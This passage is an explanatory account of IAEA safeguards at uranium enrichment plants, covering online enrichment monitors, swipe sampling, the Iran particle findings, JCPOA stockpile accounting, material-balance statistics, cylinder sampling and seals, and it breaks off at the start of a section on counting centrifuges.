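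The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO) stayed on the pipe and ran unattended. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Friend and Ide, 1994) describes a trial at Capenhurst in England, where a development model had monitored eight cascades since July 1992. The monitor confirmed that the cascades were making low-enriched uranium and detected when the flow of UF6 stopped. Friend and Ide worked for the plant's operator, so they had an interest in an instrument that could replace more intrusive checks.

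CEMO had to measure both the amount of gas in the pipe and the amount of uranium-235. It measured the gas with a small radioactive source of cadmium-109, whose 22 keV radiation the gas partly absorbed. *New generation enrichment monitoring technology for gas centrifuge enrichment plants* (2008), a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that cadmium-109 loses half its strength every 1.27 years, so technicians had to replace the source and recalibrate the monitor. It also says that operators treated the gas pressure as confidential, which limited the monitor's accuracy. CEMO could distinguish uranium enriched to about 4% from uranium enriched above 20%, but it was not built to distinguish 3.67% from 5%.

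The IAEA installed the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) at Natanz in January 2016, as the JCPOA took effect, to check that enrichment stayed at or below 3.67%. A sodium iodide crystal beside the pipe counts the 186 keV gamma rays, while sensors record pressure and temperature. A computer on the site calculates the enrichment level, stores the result and sends it out encrypted. The system can run on batteries. The agency sealed all the enclosures and covered them with a special paint that shows any attempt to tamper with them.

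The new monitor also sits in a different place. *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe* (March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues, 2016), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, explains that CEMO was on the low-pressure side of a pump, where the gas from an individual cascade is at a few torr (a torr is 1/760 of normal air pressure). OLEM is on the high-pressure side, at about 40 torr, where there is roughly ten times as much gas to measure and operators are less protective of the pressure readings. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) adds that OLEM needs no radioactive source and goes outside the cascade halls, so technicians can reach it without entering the most sensitive part of the plant.

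A drawback of this position is that the pipe there carries the mixed output of several cascades. If one of four equal cascades went from 3.67% to 8% enrichment, the mixture would rise only to about 4.75%. OLEM should detect a rise of that size, but it could not identify which cascade had caused it.

### How the pipe monitor calculates enrichment

The gas in a pipe is the opposite of the solid in a cylinder. It is so thin that it absorbs very little of its own radiation, and the count rate is proportional to the amount of uranium-235 in view. That amount is the enrichment E times the density of the gas ρ. If R is the total count rate and B is the part that does not come from the gas, then

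R − B ∝ E × ρ, and so E = K × (R − B) / ρ

The constant K depends on the detector and the pipe, and engineers find it by measuring gas of known enrichment. The density follows from the gas law, ρ = P × M / (8.314 × T), where P is the pressure in pascals, M is the mass of a mole of UF6 (0.352 kg) and T is the temperature in kelvin.

Gas at 40 torr (5,333 pascals) and 25°C (298 kelvin) has a density of 5,333 × 0.352 / (8.314 × 298) = 0.758 kg per cubic metre. If the detector records 21.2 counts a second, of which 11.8 are background, the gas accounts for the other 9.4. For one way of counting, March-Leuba and colleagues found K to be about 0.295 on a 1.5-inch steel pipe, which gives an enrichment of 0.295 × 9.4 / 0.758, or 3.66%. If the pressure rose to 50 torr, the density and the count rate from the gas would both rise by a quarter, so the result would not change.

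Ten minutes at this rate give about 12,700 counts and a statistical error of about 2% of the result, or 0.07 percentage points. After an hour, the error falls to 0.8% of the result. With the same detector and background at 3 torr, the gas would contribute only 0.7 counts a second, and the ten-minute error would be about 20% of the result. That is precise enough to distinguish 4% enrichment from 20%, which was all that CEMO had to do.

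An error in the pressure reading matters as much as an error in the count. If the pressure reading were 10% too high, the monitor would report an enrichment about 9% too low. The IAEA can install its own pressure sensor or attach a transmitter to one of the operator's gauges. The second option relies partly on the operator's equipment, so inspectors would need some way to check the gauge.

### What the Oak Ridge tests found

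In August 2014, March-Leuba and colleagues tested the OLEM components by pumping UF6 through a laboratory loop, using uranium at five enrichment levels and varying the pressure at each. They took K from the 4.62% measurements, which covered the most pressures, and checked whether it fitted the other levels.

The table gives readings calculated from their published pressures and count rates for two ways of counting. In the first, the software draws a sloping line under the 186 keV peak and counts only what rises above it. In the second, it counts everything between 165 and 220 keV and removes the background afterwards. The calculation assumes a gas temperature of 23°C, which reproduces the densities in the Oak Ridge report.

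| True enrichment | Pressures (torr) | Readings, peak above sloping line | Error | Readings, all counts in the range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71% | 9.5 to 48.5 | 0.66% to 0.79% | −7% to +11% | 0.66% to 0.71% | −7% to +1% |
| 2.97% | 7.0 to 42.5 | 3.02% to 3.21% | +2% to +8% | 2.80% to 3.04% | −6% to +2% |
| 4.62% | 15.1 to 45.6 | 4.47% to 4.74% | −3% to +3% | 4.52% to 4.75% | −2% to +3% |
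| 6.0% | 9.3 to 57.0 | 5.81% to 6.24% | −3% to +4% | 5.50% to 5.70% | −8% to −5% |
| 93.7% | 6.3 to 14.9 | about 100% | +7% | 93.9% to 94.9% | 0% to +1% |

March-Leuba and colleagues concluded that a single constant works across the whole range. That seems fair for a monitor meant mainly to catch large changes, since no reading at 6% came close to 3.67% and weapon-grade uranium was unmistakable. But the errors at some levels are too large to separate 3.67% from 3.9% with confidence, and the good results at 4.62% are partly due to the calibration.

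The first method gave a reading of about 100% for uranium enriched to 93.7%. March-Leuba and colleagues point out that they measured this uranium at low pressure, where their uncertainty of about 1 torr matters most. That uncertainty cannot fully explain the error, because the second method used the same pressures and came within about 1%. The way the software separates the peak from the background must account for some of the difference.

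These conditions were also cleaner than those in a production plant, where background radiation changes and the pipes have carried uranium for years. The tests used gas of known enrichment in a short loop, and the results exclude unreliable data.

### Uranium on the pipe walls

UF6 reacts with traces of water to form solid uranium compounds, some of which stick to the inside of the pipe. These deposits contain uranium-235 and emit the same 186 keV gamma rays as the gas. *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability* (Ely, Guerrero and colleagues, 2021) explains that the gamma rays alone don't show whether they came from the gas or the deposits. *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor* (Smith, Jarman and colleagues, 2016) calls separating the gas signal from the background the key challenge of the measurement.

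The effect can be large enough to matter for a limit. In the worked example, the gas contributed 9.4 counts a second. If deposits added one more count a second and the software attributed it to the gas, the monitor would report 4.05% instead of 3.66%, and Iran would appear to have broken the agreement. Overestimating the deposits' contribution would lower the reported figure and could hide a real increase.

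OLEM's standard correction uses changes in pressure. When the pressure falls, so does the signal from the gas, but the deposits keep emitting at the same rate. The software plots the count rate against the gas density and fits a straight line. The slope gives the enrichment, and the count rate at zero density is the background. March-Leuba and colleagues tested this on simulated gas enriched to 5%, with a background that shifted over time, and the average results were between 4.98% and 5.01%.

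The correction works only if the pressure varies, and in a plant that runs steadily it may barely vary. For such cases, the software has another mode in which the user supplies the background. The user can estimate the background by assuming the declared enrichment is correct and working backwards. The monitor would then detect any later change, but it could not show that the declaration was correct. Inspectors would have to establish that separately, for example with a sample.

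Several teams have proposed to measure the deposits directly. *Multi-detector system approach for unattended uranium enrichment monitoring* (2018) describes a prototype built at Los Alamos with two detectors, one positioned to get most of its signal from the gas and the other from the deposits. Comparing the two signals gives the correction without waiting for the pressure to change. In 2021, Ely and colleagues were working on a similar idea, using arrays of small cadmium zinc telluride detectors that view the pipe through different openings. They hoped this would also make the monitor smaller and lighter, but their results were still from computer models.

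Inspectors can also measure the amount of gas without a pressure reading. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1999) describes a monitor that inspectors used in Ohio, where the United States was diluting surplus highly enriched uranium. The monitor counted the 186 keV gamma rays from uranium-235 and used a cobalt-57 source to make all the uranium give off X-rays. The ratio of the two signals gave the enrichment. Inspectors used the monitor on announced and unannounced visits until October 1998 and left it under seal between visits. Like CEMO, it needed a radioactive source, which OLEM's designers wanted to avoid.

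With OLEM, the IAEA planned to take fewer samples at Natanz but to keep sending some to the laboratory, because laboratory analysis is more precise. OLEM detects a change in enrichment within minutes or hours, and the laboratory then measures the new level from a sample.

### Swipe samples

All three methods so far measure uranium that is in front of the inspector, but a swipe sample can show what was there before. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, every process releases small amounts of material, however well the equipment is sealed. In an enrichment plant, escaping UF6 turns into solid particles that settle on floors, pipes and tools.

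An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth 10 cm square, which picks up millions of dust particles. Wagman describes the precautions against stray uranium. Inspectors first swipe their own clothes, to record anything they have brought with them. They work in pairs, where one touches the used cloths and the other handles only clean equipment. Laboratory staff relabel the samples so that analysts do not know where they came from, and at least two laboratories examine each sample in detail.

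The laboratory can dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average composition, which takes three to four weeks. This bulk analysis is best for detecting whether the cloth holds any uranium or plutonium. To find the highest enrichment level, analysts must measure particles individually. If a cloth held a thousand equal particles, 999 enriched to 3.5% and one to 80%, the average would be about 3.6%, which would not raise suspicion.

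A uranium particle one micrometre across weighs only a few trillionths of a gram. The usual method of measuring such particles, secondary ion mass spectrometry, uses a beam of ions to knock atoms out of one particle at a time, then sorts the atoms by mass. An older method requires technicians to choose which particles to measure first. According to NS Energy, they put the particles on a plastic plate and expose them to neutrons in a reactor. The neutrons split uranium-235 atoms, which leaves tracks in the plastic, and a trained analyst picks out the particles with the most tracks to measure in a mass spectrometer.

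Particle analysis takes a few days, not counting shipping and screening, according to Wagman. However, capacity is limited. The IAEA collected just over 470 environmental samples in 2021 and sent about 80% of them to 16 outside laboratories. *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (2026), a workshop paper, still describes both particle methods as expensive and slow. Spectroscopy (2025) reported that researchers at Oak Ridge, among others, are working on faster methods.

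Particles are useful because each one keeps the composition it had when it formed. If UF6 at 60% enters a pipe full of gas at 5%, the two mix, and a later measurement of the gas would not reveal the 60% material. But if an operator enriches to 60% for a week and then returns to 5%, new particles at 5% settle among the old ones without changing them. The highest enrichment level ever present was therefore at least that of the most enriched particle on the cloth.

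Removing every trace is also difficult. Stephan Vogt, an IAEA scientist, compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where a speck of dust remains however much one cleans. Swipes are therefore the best choice when inspectors suspect undeclared past activity. Inspectors need access to the right surfaces, but only for long enough to wipe them.

A particle doesn't show how much uranium was enriched to that level, or why. A short fluctuation in a cascade can leave the same kind of particle as deliberate production. Inspectors found particles enriched up to 83.7% at Fordow in 2023, and the dispute was over which of these two explanations was right. A particle also doesn't show where the enrichment took place, since equipment can carry particles from one place to another.

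### The particles found in Iran in 2003

The risk of misreading a particle became clear in Iran. Iran had secretly tested centrifuges at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), Iran kept inspectors out of the workshop in February 2003, refused to let them take swipes there in March, and renovated part of it to prevent them from detecting nuclear material.

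Despite the renovation, inspectors' samples contained highly enriched uranium, both at Kalaye and on centrifuge parts at the Natanz pilot plant. A diplomat told the news agency AFP that some of it was enriched to as much as 80% (Dawn, *HEU traces found in Iran*, 2004). The IAEA's Board also asked Iran to explain a cluster of particles enriched to 36% (IAEA, 2004). Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% with centrifuges.

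The particles seemed to show that Iran had made weapon-grade or nearly weapon-grade uranium in a secret plant. Iran said the uranium had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the IAEA had traced the parts to Pakistan.

To test this explanation, the agency needed particles from the supplier's side. In May 2005 it received centrifuge components from another member state, and its laboratory finished analysing swipes from them in early August. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) says the results "tend, on balance" to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. This cautious finding does not cover the rest of the highly enriched particles or any of the low-enriched ones. The IAEA (2006) was still looking for the source of both early the next year.

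The swipes raised an alarm that turned out to be mostly false, and the agency needed about two years and another country's help to learn this. They were still valuable because they helped show that Iran's declaration was incomplete, as the inspectors had suspected, even though Iran had probably not made the highly enriched uranium. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*, Iran admitted to the secret centrifuge tests at Kalaye only after inspectors had found the particles there.

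### The four methods compared

| Method | What it detects | Accuracy | Delay | How an operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma detector on a cylinder | Enrichment of the outer 1.5 cm of UF6 | About 3% to 7% of the reading for low-enriched uranium | Minutes | Hide different uranium deeper inside, or mislead the inspector about the wall |
| Sample and mass spectrometry | Enrichment of the sample | About 0.1% of the reading for low-enriched uranium, including sampling | Three weeks or more from Iran | Provide a sample that does not match the rest of the uranium, or swap it on the way |
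| OLEM | Enrichment of the gas in one pipe, day and night | Within 3% at the calibration level and 11% at the others in Oak Ridge's tests | Minutes to hours | Send the gas through a pipe without a monitor, or falsify the pressure signal |
| Swipe and particle analysis | Enrichment of single particles, including old ones | Shows the level of each particle but not how much uranium there was | A few days for the analysis, plus shipping and screening | Refuse access, or blame contaminated equipment |

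## Accounting for the stockpile

An enrichment level is a percentage, so inspectors also need to know the total amount of uranium to calculate how much uranium-235 a state holds. They weigh cylinders to find the total. To check whether any uranium is missing, they compare the amount in storage with the operator's records of what came in and went out.

### Weighing the cylinders

Enrichment plants keep natural uranium and tails in large cylinders that hold about 12.5 tonnes of UF6, and enriched product in smaller ones that hold about 2.3 tonnes. The operator weighs a full cylinder and subtracts its empty weight. UF6 is 67.6% uranium by weight, so 2,270 kg of it contains about 1,535 kg of uranium. At 5% enrichment, 77 kg of that is uranium-235, so one full product cylinder holds about one significant quantity.

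Durst and colleagues put the usual error of an operator's scales at about 0.01% of the total weight, or 0.3 kg for a full product cylinder. Inspectors can bring portable load cells, which convert weight into an electrical signal, but these have an error of 1% to 5%. Even at 1%, the error for the same cylinder would be about 29 kg, and that much UF6 enriched to 5% contains about 1 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors therefore rely mostly on the operator's scales. They can test a scale with their own check weight, or take the signal straight from its electronics, which makes it harder for the operator to alter the reading.

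A gap remains because, as Boyer notes, inspectors do not usually verify the weight of the empty cylinder. If a cylinder were 50 kg heavier than its stamped weight, the operator could remove 50 kg of UF6 and the full cylinder would still weigh the right amount. That UF6 would contain only 1.7 kg of uranium-235, so the operator would need about 45 such cylinders to hide one significant quantity.

### The 300 kg limit in Iran

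The JCPOA's 300 kg ceiling applied to UF6 "or the equivalent in different chemical forms". To add the forms together, the IAEA converts each to kilograms of uranium. A mole of uranium weighs 238.03 g and a mole of UF6 weighs 352.02 g, so the limit was 300 × 238.03 / 352.02, or 202.8 kg of uranium. Uranium dioxide, the material used in reactor fuel, is 88% uranium, so about 230 kg of it would have reached the limit.

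The table shows what the IAEA counted on two occasions. The first column comes from *Analysis of the IAEA's Eighth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* (2017), by Albright and Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The second comes from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019).

| Form | Uranium, November 2017 | Uranium, 1 July 2019 |
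|---|---|---|
| UF6 | 85.9 kg | 184.1 kg |
| Oxides (in 2019, also their intermediate products) | 1.4 kg | 10.4 kg |
| Fuel assemblies and rods | 4.3 kg | 4.3 kg |
| Liquid and solid scrap | 4.8 kg | 6.2 kg |
| Left inside the equipment of a powder plant | 0.3 kg | none listed |
| Total | 96.7 kg | 205.0 kg |

The 2019 total was Iran's first breach of the limit. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, announced on 1 July that the country had passed 300 kg. According to IRNA (2019), Iran's state news agency, an IAEA spokesman said inspectors were in place and would report once they had verified the stock. The IAEA confirmed the breach the same day and reported it to its Board of Governors and the UN Security Council.

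Iran was over the limit by 2.2 kg of uranium, or about 1%. The UF6 alone came to 272 kg, under 300 kg, so the finding depended on the rule that oxides, fuel and scrap also count. If Iran had disputed the finding, the argument would probably have been about the scrap, which is harder to measure than a full cylinder of UF6. The excess contained only about 80 g of uranium-235. According to The Iran Primer, at the end of August the stock was still many tonnes smaller than before the agreement, and the breaches had not significantly changed the breakout time.

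Before the breach, Iran had to dilute any enriched uranium above the limit to the level of natural uranium or sell it abroad in return for natural uranium. Some material did not count toward the limit. The JCPOA itself exempted Russian-made fuel for Russian-supplied reactors, and other foreign-made fuel if the supplier and Iran had certified it. Fuel made in Iran was exempt only if a working group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into UF6. Uranium still inside the enrichment plants did count (IAEA, 2025).

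The Joint Commission later exempted more uranium from the limit. Press TV (2016), an Iranian state broadcaster, quoted a decision that excluded solid waste contaminated with low-enriched uranium, on the ground that Iran could not recover the uranium. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) also excluded uranium stuck inside the equipment of a plant that makes uranium dioxide powder. Iran had to flush the equipment with depleted uranium, and for 15 years it could not build or run a plant to recover the mixture. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, reported that after such exclusions the counted stock was about half the limit, which Iran had recently come close to reaching.

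Some of these exclusions are easy to defend, since a limit meant to lengthen breakout time need not cover unusable uranium. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* doubted that the mixing was complete, because a ban on recovery plants would be unnecessary if recovery were impossible. Albright and Stricker also objected that the IAEA did not publish the exempted amounts. Outsiders could therefore see that the counted stock was under the limit, but not how much enriched uranium Iran had in total. The secrecy seems harder to justify than the exemptions, because publishing a total would have revealed little about how the centrifuges work. Since June 2025, inspectors have been unable to verify the stock at all.

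### The material balance

Weighing what is in store does not show whether anything has left. For that, the operator and the inspectors draw up a balance for each material balance area, usually once a year:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. The first three terms give the stock that should be there according to the books, and the fourth is the stock counted in a physical inventory. A positive MUF means the physical stock is smaller than expected. There is one balance for all uranium and another for uranium-235, because an operator could swap enriched uranium for the same weight of depleted uranium without changing the balance for all uranium.

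In a store of sealed cylinders, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. But an enrichment plant opens its cylinders and turns the contents into gas, so the measured stock always differs somewhat from the records. The IAEA's 1985 booklet lists measurement error, unmeasured stock, unmeasured losses and diversion as possible causes. In a centrifuge plant, some uranium also collects on pipe walls, in chemical traps and in waste, where it is hard to measure.

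Boyer's estimates of Iran's enrichment up to 2014, based on the IAEA's public reports, show how sensitive the sum can be. The calculation below uses his figures and ignores the small amount of gas in the machines.

| | Uranium | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 91,167 kg | 648.2 kg |
| Product taken out | 8,025 kg | 280.1 kg |
| Tails taken out | 83,142 kg | 404.1 kg |
| Difference (MUF) | 0 kg | −36.0 kg |

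The total uranium balances exactly, but the figures show 36 kg more uranium-235 coming out than going in, which is impossible. The error is probably in his estimate that the tails contained about 0.49% uranium-235. At 0.44%, the balance would close. There are so many tonnes of tails that an error of 0.05 percentage points can add half a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium to the accounts, or hide the loss of that much. These were rough estimates for a lecture. Inspectors would have sampled the tails and had smaller errors, but those errors would still be multiplied by the tonnage of tails.

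Inspectors therefore have to judge whether the MUF is larger than measurement error could explain. They estimate the error in each of the four terms and combine them into a standard deviation, σ. If the errors are independent, σ² is the sum of the four squared errors. According to *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009), the IAEA sets its limit of error at 2σ, which measurement error alone would exceed about 5% of the time, and its alarm for diversion at 3σ, which would give a false alarm in about one balance in 370. If an operator removes exactly 3σ of material, the chance of an alarm is 50%, because measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it.

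The IAEA also uses a fixed threshold of 75 kg of uranium-235. Durst and colleagues write that if material unaccounted for (MUF), its running total over several years, or the differences between shippers' and receivers' figures approach this amount, the agency may ask to check cylinders again and to measure what has collected in the cascades, traps and waste. If the discrepancy stays at 75 kg or more, the agency may declare an anomaly and report it to its Board.

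### What the books can miss at a large plant

If a plant makes 45 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5% every month, its product for a year contains 27 tonnes of uranium-235. Boyer and colleagues report that the IAEA expects an enrichment plant's measurements to be accurate to 0.2%, the smallest uncertainty it expects from any type of plant that handles nuclear material in bulk. If that uncertainty applies to the whole year's product, one standard deviation is 54 kg of uranium-235.

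A loss of 75 kg, one significant quantity, is only 1.4 standard deviations, while the 3σ alarm threshold is 162 kg. If the errors are normally distributed, a 75 kg loss would set off the alarm only about 5% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 75 kg would catch half of such losses, but a plant that had lost nothing would set off a false alarm about one year in twelve. To catch 95% of 75 kg losses with a false alarm rate of 5%, the plant would have to cut its standard deviation to 23 kg, or less than 0.09% of the product.

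Boyer and colleagues reach a similar result for a plant with a capacity of 3 million SWU a year. The standard deviation of the error is about 0.7 significant quantities in the product, 1.0 in the feed and 0.4 in the tails. If these errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is about 1.3 significant quantities. Some of the error may cancel, since a scale that reads slightly high would overstate both the material entering the plant and the material leaving it.

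Measuring more cylinders does not reduce an error that all the measurements share, such as one from a wrongly calibrated instrument. The figure of 54 kg assumes an error of this kind. The product in the example fills about 350 cylinders a year, and if each measurement had an independent error of 0.2%, most of the errors would cancel and the total would be uncertain by only about 3 kg.

More frequent balances would help detect a sudden theft. The plant's monthly product contains 2.25 tonnes of uranium-235, and a standard deviation of 0.2% is 4.5 kg, so the loss of 75 kg in one month would be unmistakable. But if an operator took 6.25 kg a month for a year, each balance would still be off by only 1.4 standard deviations. Monthly balances are also expensive if somebody has to measure everything inside the plant, which is part of the appeal of the continuous weighing at Georges Besse II.

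The problem depends on the size of the plant. Albright and Stricker estimated that Natanz under the JCPOA could make up to 100 kg of UF6 a month. A year's output at 3.67% enrichment would contain about 30 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity, and 0.2% of that is 60 g. The limits on Iran's plant also made its accounts much easier to check. In 1985, the IAEA could still write that accounting alone was enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity or less at most plants that handled material in bulk.

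### Choosing which cylinders to check

An operator can also steal uranium without creating any MUF, by removing it from a cylinder and leaving the full amount in the books. Only a measurement of that cylinder would reveal the theft. Inspectors therefore measure some of the cylinders, subtract each result from the operator's figure, and scale up the differences to the whole stock to get a total called D. MUF minus D is the inspectors' own estimate of how much uranium is missing. A D more than three standard deviations above zero is also evidence of diversion.

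Inspectors rarely have time to measure every cylinder, so they choose some at random. Suppose there are N cylinders, the operator has falsified d of them, and inspectors check n. The chance of missing any one falsified cylinder is 1 − n/N. The chance of missing all of them, β, is therefore approximately (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Solving for n gives the IAEA's sampling formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

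The number d depends on how the operator spreads the theft. To obtain a significant quantity, the operator could empty one cylinder of 5% uranium, take a tenth from each of ten, or take a hundredth from each of a hundred. With 200 cylinders in store and a 50% chance of detection (β = 0.5), the formula gives:

| Uranium-235 missing from each cylinder | Cylinders falsified | Checks needed | What a check must detect |
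|---|---|---|---|
| 77 kg | 1 | 100 | All the enriched uranium missing |
| 7.7 kg | 10 | 14 | A tenth missing |
| 0.77 kg | 100 | 2 | A hundredth missing |

Spreading the theft across more cylinders makes inspectors more likely to pick a falsified one but less likely to notice anything wrong with it. If the operator removed a tenth of the UF6 from a cylinder, a scale would show that 227 kg was missing. A careful operator would replace it with depleted uranium. If the replacement were 0.3% enriched, the cylinder's average enrichment would fall from 5% to 4.53%, a drop of 9%. A handheld sodium iodide detector has an error of about 7%, so one reading could not establish whether the cylinder had been falsified. If the depleted uranium were in the middle of the cylinder, the detector would not register it at all. To detect the theft of only a hundredth of the UF6, inspectors would need to have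 a sample analyzed in a laboratory.

The IAEA calls these three cases gross, partial and bias defects. Inspectors cannot know which strategy an operator has chosen, so they prepare for all three by checking many cylinders quickly and taking laboratory samples from a few.

Boyer and colleagues worked out such a plan for their plant, which handles 1,610 cylinders a year. For a 50% chance of detection, inspectors would check 406 cylinders. With the portable detectors of the time, they would need laboratory samples from 109 of these. Fifty of the samples would come from the tails, because portable detectors measure depleted uranium poorly. Boyer and colleagues then compared other instruments. A low-grade monitor that measured both flow and enrichment in the pipes would save inspectors' time but raise the number of samples to 153, because flow meters are less accurate than scales. A better version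 would cut it to 38, and an enrichment monitor combined with the operator's own scales would cut it to 15. Inspectors would check the same number of cylinders in every case, but with better instruments, fewer cylinders would need slow and expensive laboratory analysis.

Raising the chance of detection above 50% requires inspectors to check many more cylinders. To find a single falsified cylinder among 200 with 90% probability, they would have to check 180. Even a 50% chance of detection might deter a state that wanted one bomb's worth of uranium, particularly if it had to take that risk again with every theft.

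### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras let inspectors tell whether anyone has touched the cylinders they have already measured. If no one has, they can rely on the earlier result instead of doing all this work again at every visit. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge."

A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, so it does not need to be strong. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small two-part cap that closes over the joined ends of a wire. Before issuing it, technicians record the random marks on the inside of the cap. An inspector later cuts the wire and takes the cap back for comparison, which would reveal wrong marks if the cap had been copied or damage if it had been forced. An electro-optical seal instead sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time if the light stops, which happens when someone opens or cuts the loop. Inspectors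 can read the record on the spot, and some models transmit it.

Cameras can record movements that seals cannot. During the yearly inventory, for example, inspectors often set up temporary cameras where cylinders enter and leave the process, to check that nobody moves a counted cylinder and presents it again. The cameras sit in sealed housings, and modern ones digitally sign each picture so that inspectors can detect if it has been altered or replaced. Inspectors check the pictures for movements that do not match the operator's records, and for gaps or blocked views.

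Seals can create a lot of work. Durst and colleagues write that the IAEA replaces hundreds of them during a yearly inventory, mostly on tails cylinders, which accumulate at a plant by the thousand. The agency has proposed sealing cylinders in groups with electronic seals that it can read remotely. This would save labour, but one broken seal would cast doubt on the whole group.

Samples face the same risk. When Boyer and colleagues wrote, inspectors kept the samples from each plant in a sealed cabinet on site for the whole accounting year. If the seal broke, even by accident, inspectors could lose confidence in every sample inside.

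When a seal breaks or a camera fails, the operator must tell the IAEA by the fastest means available. The cause is often innocent, such as an emergency, a failed light or equipment in front of the lens. According to the 1985 booklet, a broken seal does not by itself show that anyone has removed material. Inspectors settle the question by measuring the material again. For one cylinder, they weigh it, take a gamma reading and perhaps take a sample. If one cylinder in a hall of 200 product cylinders were empty, they could have to check 100 to have an even chance of finding it.

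Inspectors can remeasure only the material that is still at the plant. If cylinders left while the cameras were off, inspectors have to rely on the operator's account of what was removed, unless they can find the cylinders at their destination. An intact seal shows that a cylinder's contents haven't changed since they were measured, so it would not reveal that inspectors had missed depleted uranium in the middle of the cylinder the first time.

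### A station that checks every cylinder

Sampling would be unnecessary if a machine could measure every cylinder as it passed. The IAEA has explored such a machine, the Unattended Cylinder Verification Station, which would stand at the operator's scales or on the route between the storage and process areas. It would identify, weigh and photograph each cylinder, measure the uranium inside, and send the results to inspectors. A product cylinder would pass through once when empty, again when full, and a last time before leaving the plant.

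*Viability Study for an Unattended UF6 Cylinder Verification Station* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes an eight-month trial of a prototype at a Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina, beginning in April 2015. A crane lifted each arriving cylinder onto a platform fitted with load cells and radiation detectors, where it stayed for at least seven minutes in view of two cameras. The prototype recorded more than 300 measurements. The team excluded those of unusual cylinders and those disturbed by other cylinders nearby, which left 229 to analyse.

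The prototype carried two competing instruments. The first, HEVA, had three sodium iodide detectors along one side of the cylinder. They counted the 186 keV gamma rays from uranium-235. They also counted the gamma rays produced when neutrons from the uranium struck the detectors or the iron around them. The second, PNEM, counted neutrons directly, using 24 tubes of helium-3 gas in two blocks of plastic beneath the cylinder.

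Neutrons are useful because they can escape from the middle of a cylinder, whereas the 186 keV gamma rays escape only from the outer layer. Radiation from uranium-234, a rare isotope, produces most of these neutrons by knocking them out of the fluorine in UF6. Centrifuges enrich uranium-234 along with uranium-235, so inspectors who know the usual ratio between the two can calculate the total mass of uranium-235 from a neutron count. PNEM also looked for neutrons that arrived almost together, a sign that uranium-235 had split inside the cylinder.

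The table shows how far the results typically differed from the operators' declarations, as one standard deviation. The enrichment figures combine two signals from each instrument.

| Cylinders | Enrichment, HEVA | Enrichment, PNEM | Uranium-235 mass, HEVA | Uranium-235 mass, PNEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 229 | 5.4% | 10.6% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| 166 from URENCO plants | 4.3% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
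| 66 from URENCO's plant in New Mexico | 3.5% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 50 from URENCO's plant at Capenhurst | 3.5% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The IAEA wanted to measure the mass of uranium-235 with an error of no more than 3%. Both instruments achieved this for cylinders from a single plant but not for cylinders from several, because the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 varies between plants. At an enrichment plant, inspectors could calibrate the station for local conditions. Handheld detectors cannot measure the total mass of uranium-235, so even a measurement with a 3% error would be a new capability. For enrichment, Smith and colleagues compared their results with targets of 5.4% and 5.8% for handheld detectors. The IAEA's 2022 value for an electrically cooled germanium detector is 2.7%, and only PNEM had a smaller error, on the cylinders from New Mexico.

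The load cells did not work for part of the trial, so the team used the operator's figure for the mass of uranium when calculating the combined enrichment results. This makes those results less independent of the operator than a finished station's should be. A software fault ruined HEVA's data for 14 cylinders. HEVA was also wrong by more than 30% on two of the three cylinders of natural uranium, which suggests that it would measure feed and tails poorly.

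The most promising result was that PNEM's neutron count for the same cylinder varied by less than 0.2% in 18 measurements of four cylinders. A station could record this count as a fingerprint and check it when the cylinder returned. Smith and colleagues say that this is not equivalent to a seal, but it checks the uranium itself, which a seal does not.

The team then used a computer model to estimate how much depleted uranium an operator could hide in the middle of a cylinder of uranium enriched to 4%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, PNEM had a better than 90% chance of detecting the switch when about 8% of the contents had been replaced with depleted uranium. HEVA had the same chance at about 13%. With an earlier fingerprint for comparison, PNEM could detect a switch of less than 0.5%.

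These figures suggest that a station would make it very difficult to steal a significant quantity by taking a little from each of many cylinders. A full cylinder at 4% enrichment contains about 62 kg of uranium-235. An operator who replaced 4% of the contents, half the amount PNEM can reliably detect, would gain about 2.5 kg per cylinder and need about 30 cylinders for a significant quantity. If the signal shrinks in proportion to the amount replaced, each cylinder would still have about a 30% chance of raising an alarm, and the operator would almost certainly trigger several. Inspectors would have to distinguish those alarms from the three or four false alarms expected each year at a plant that fills 350 product cylinders annually.

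## Counting centrifuges and checking how they are connected

Centrifuges are easier to account for than uranium because they are whole objects. Inspectors can count them without measurement error, so the books should balance exactly:

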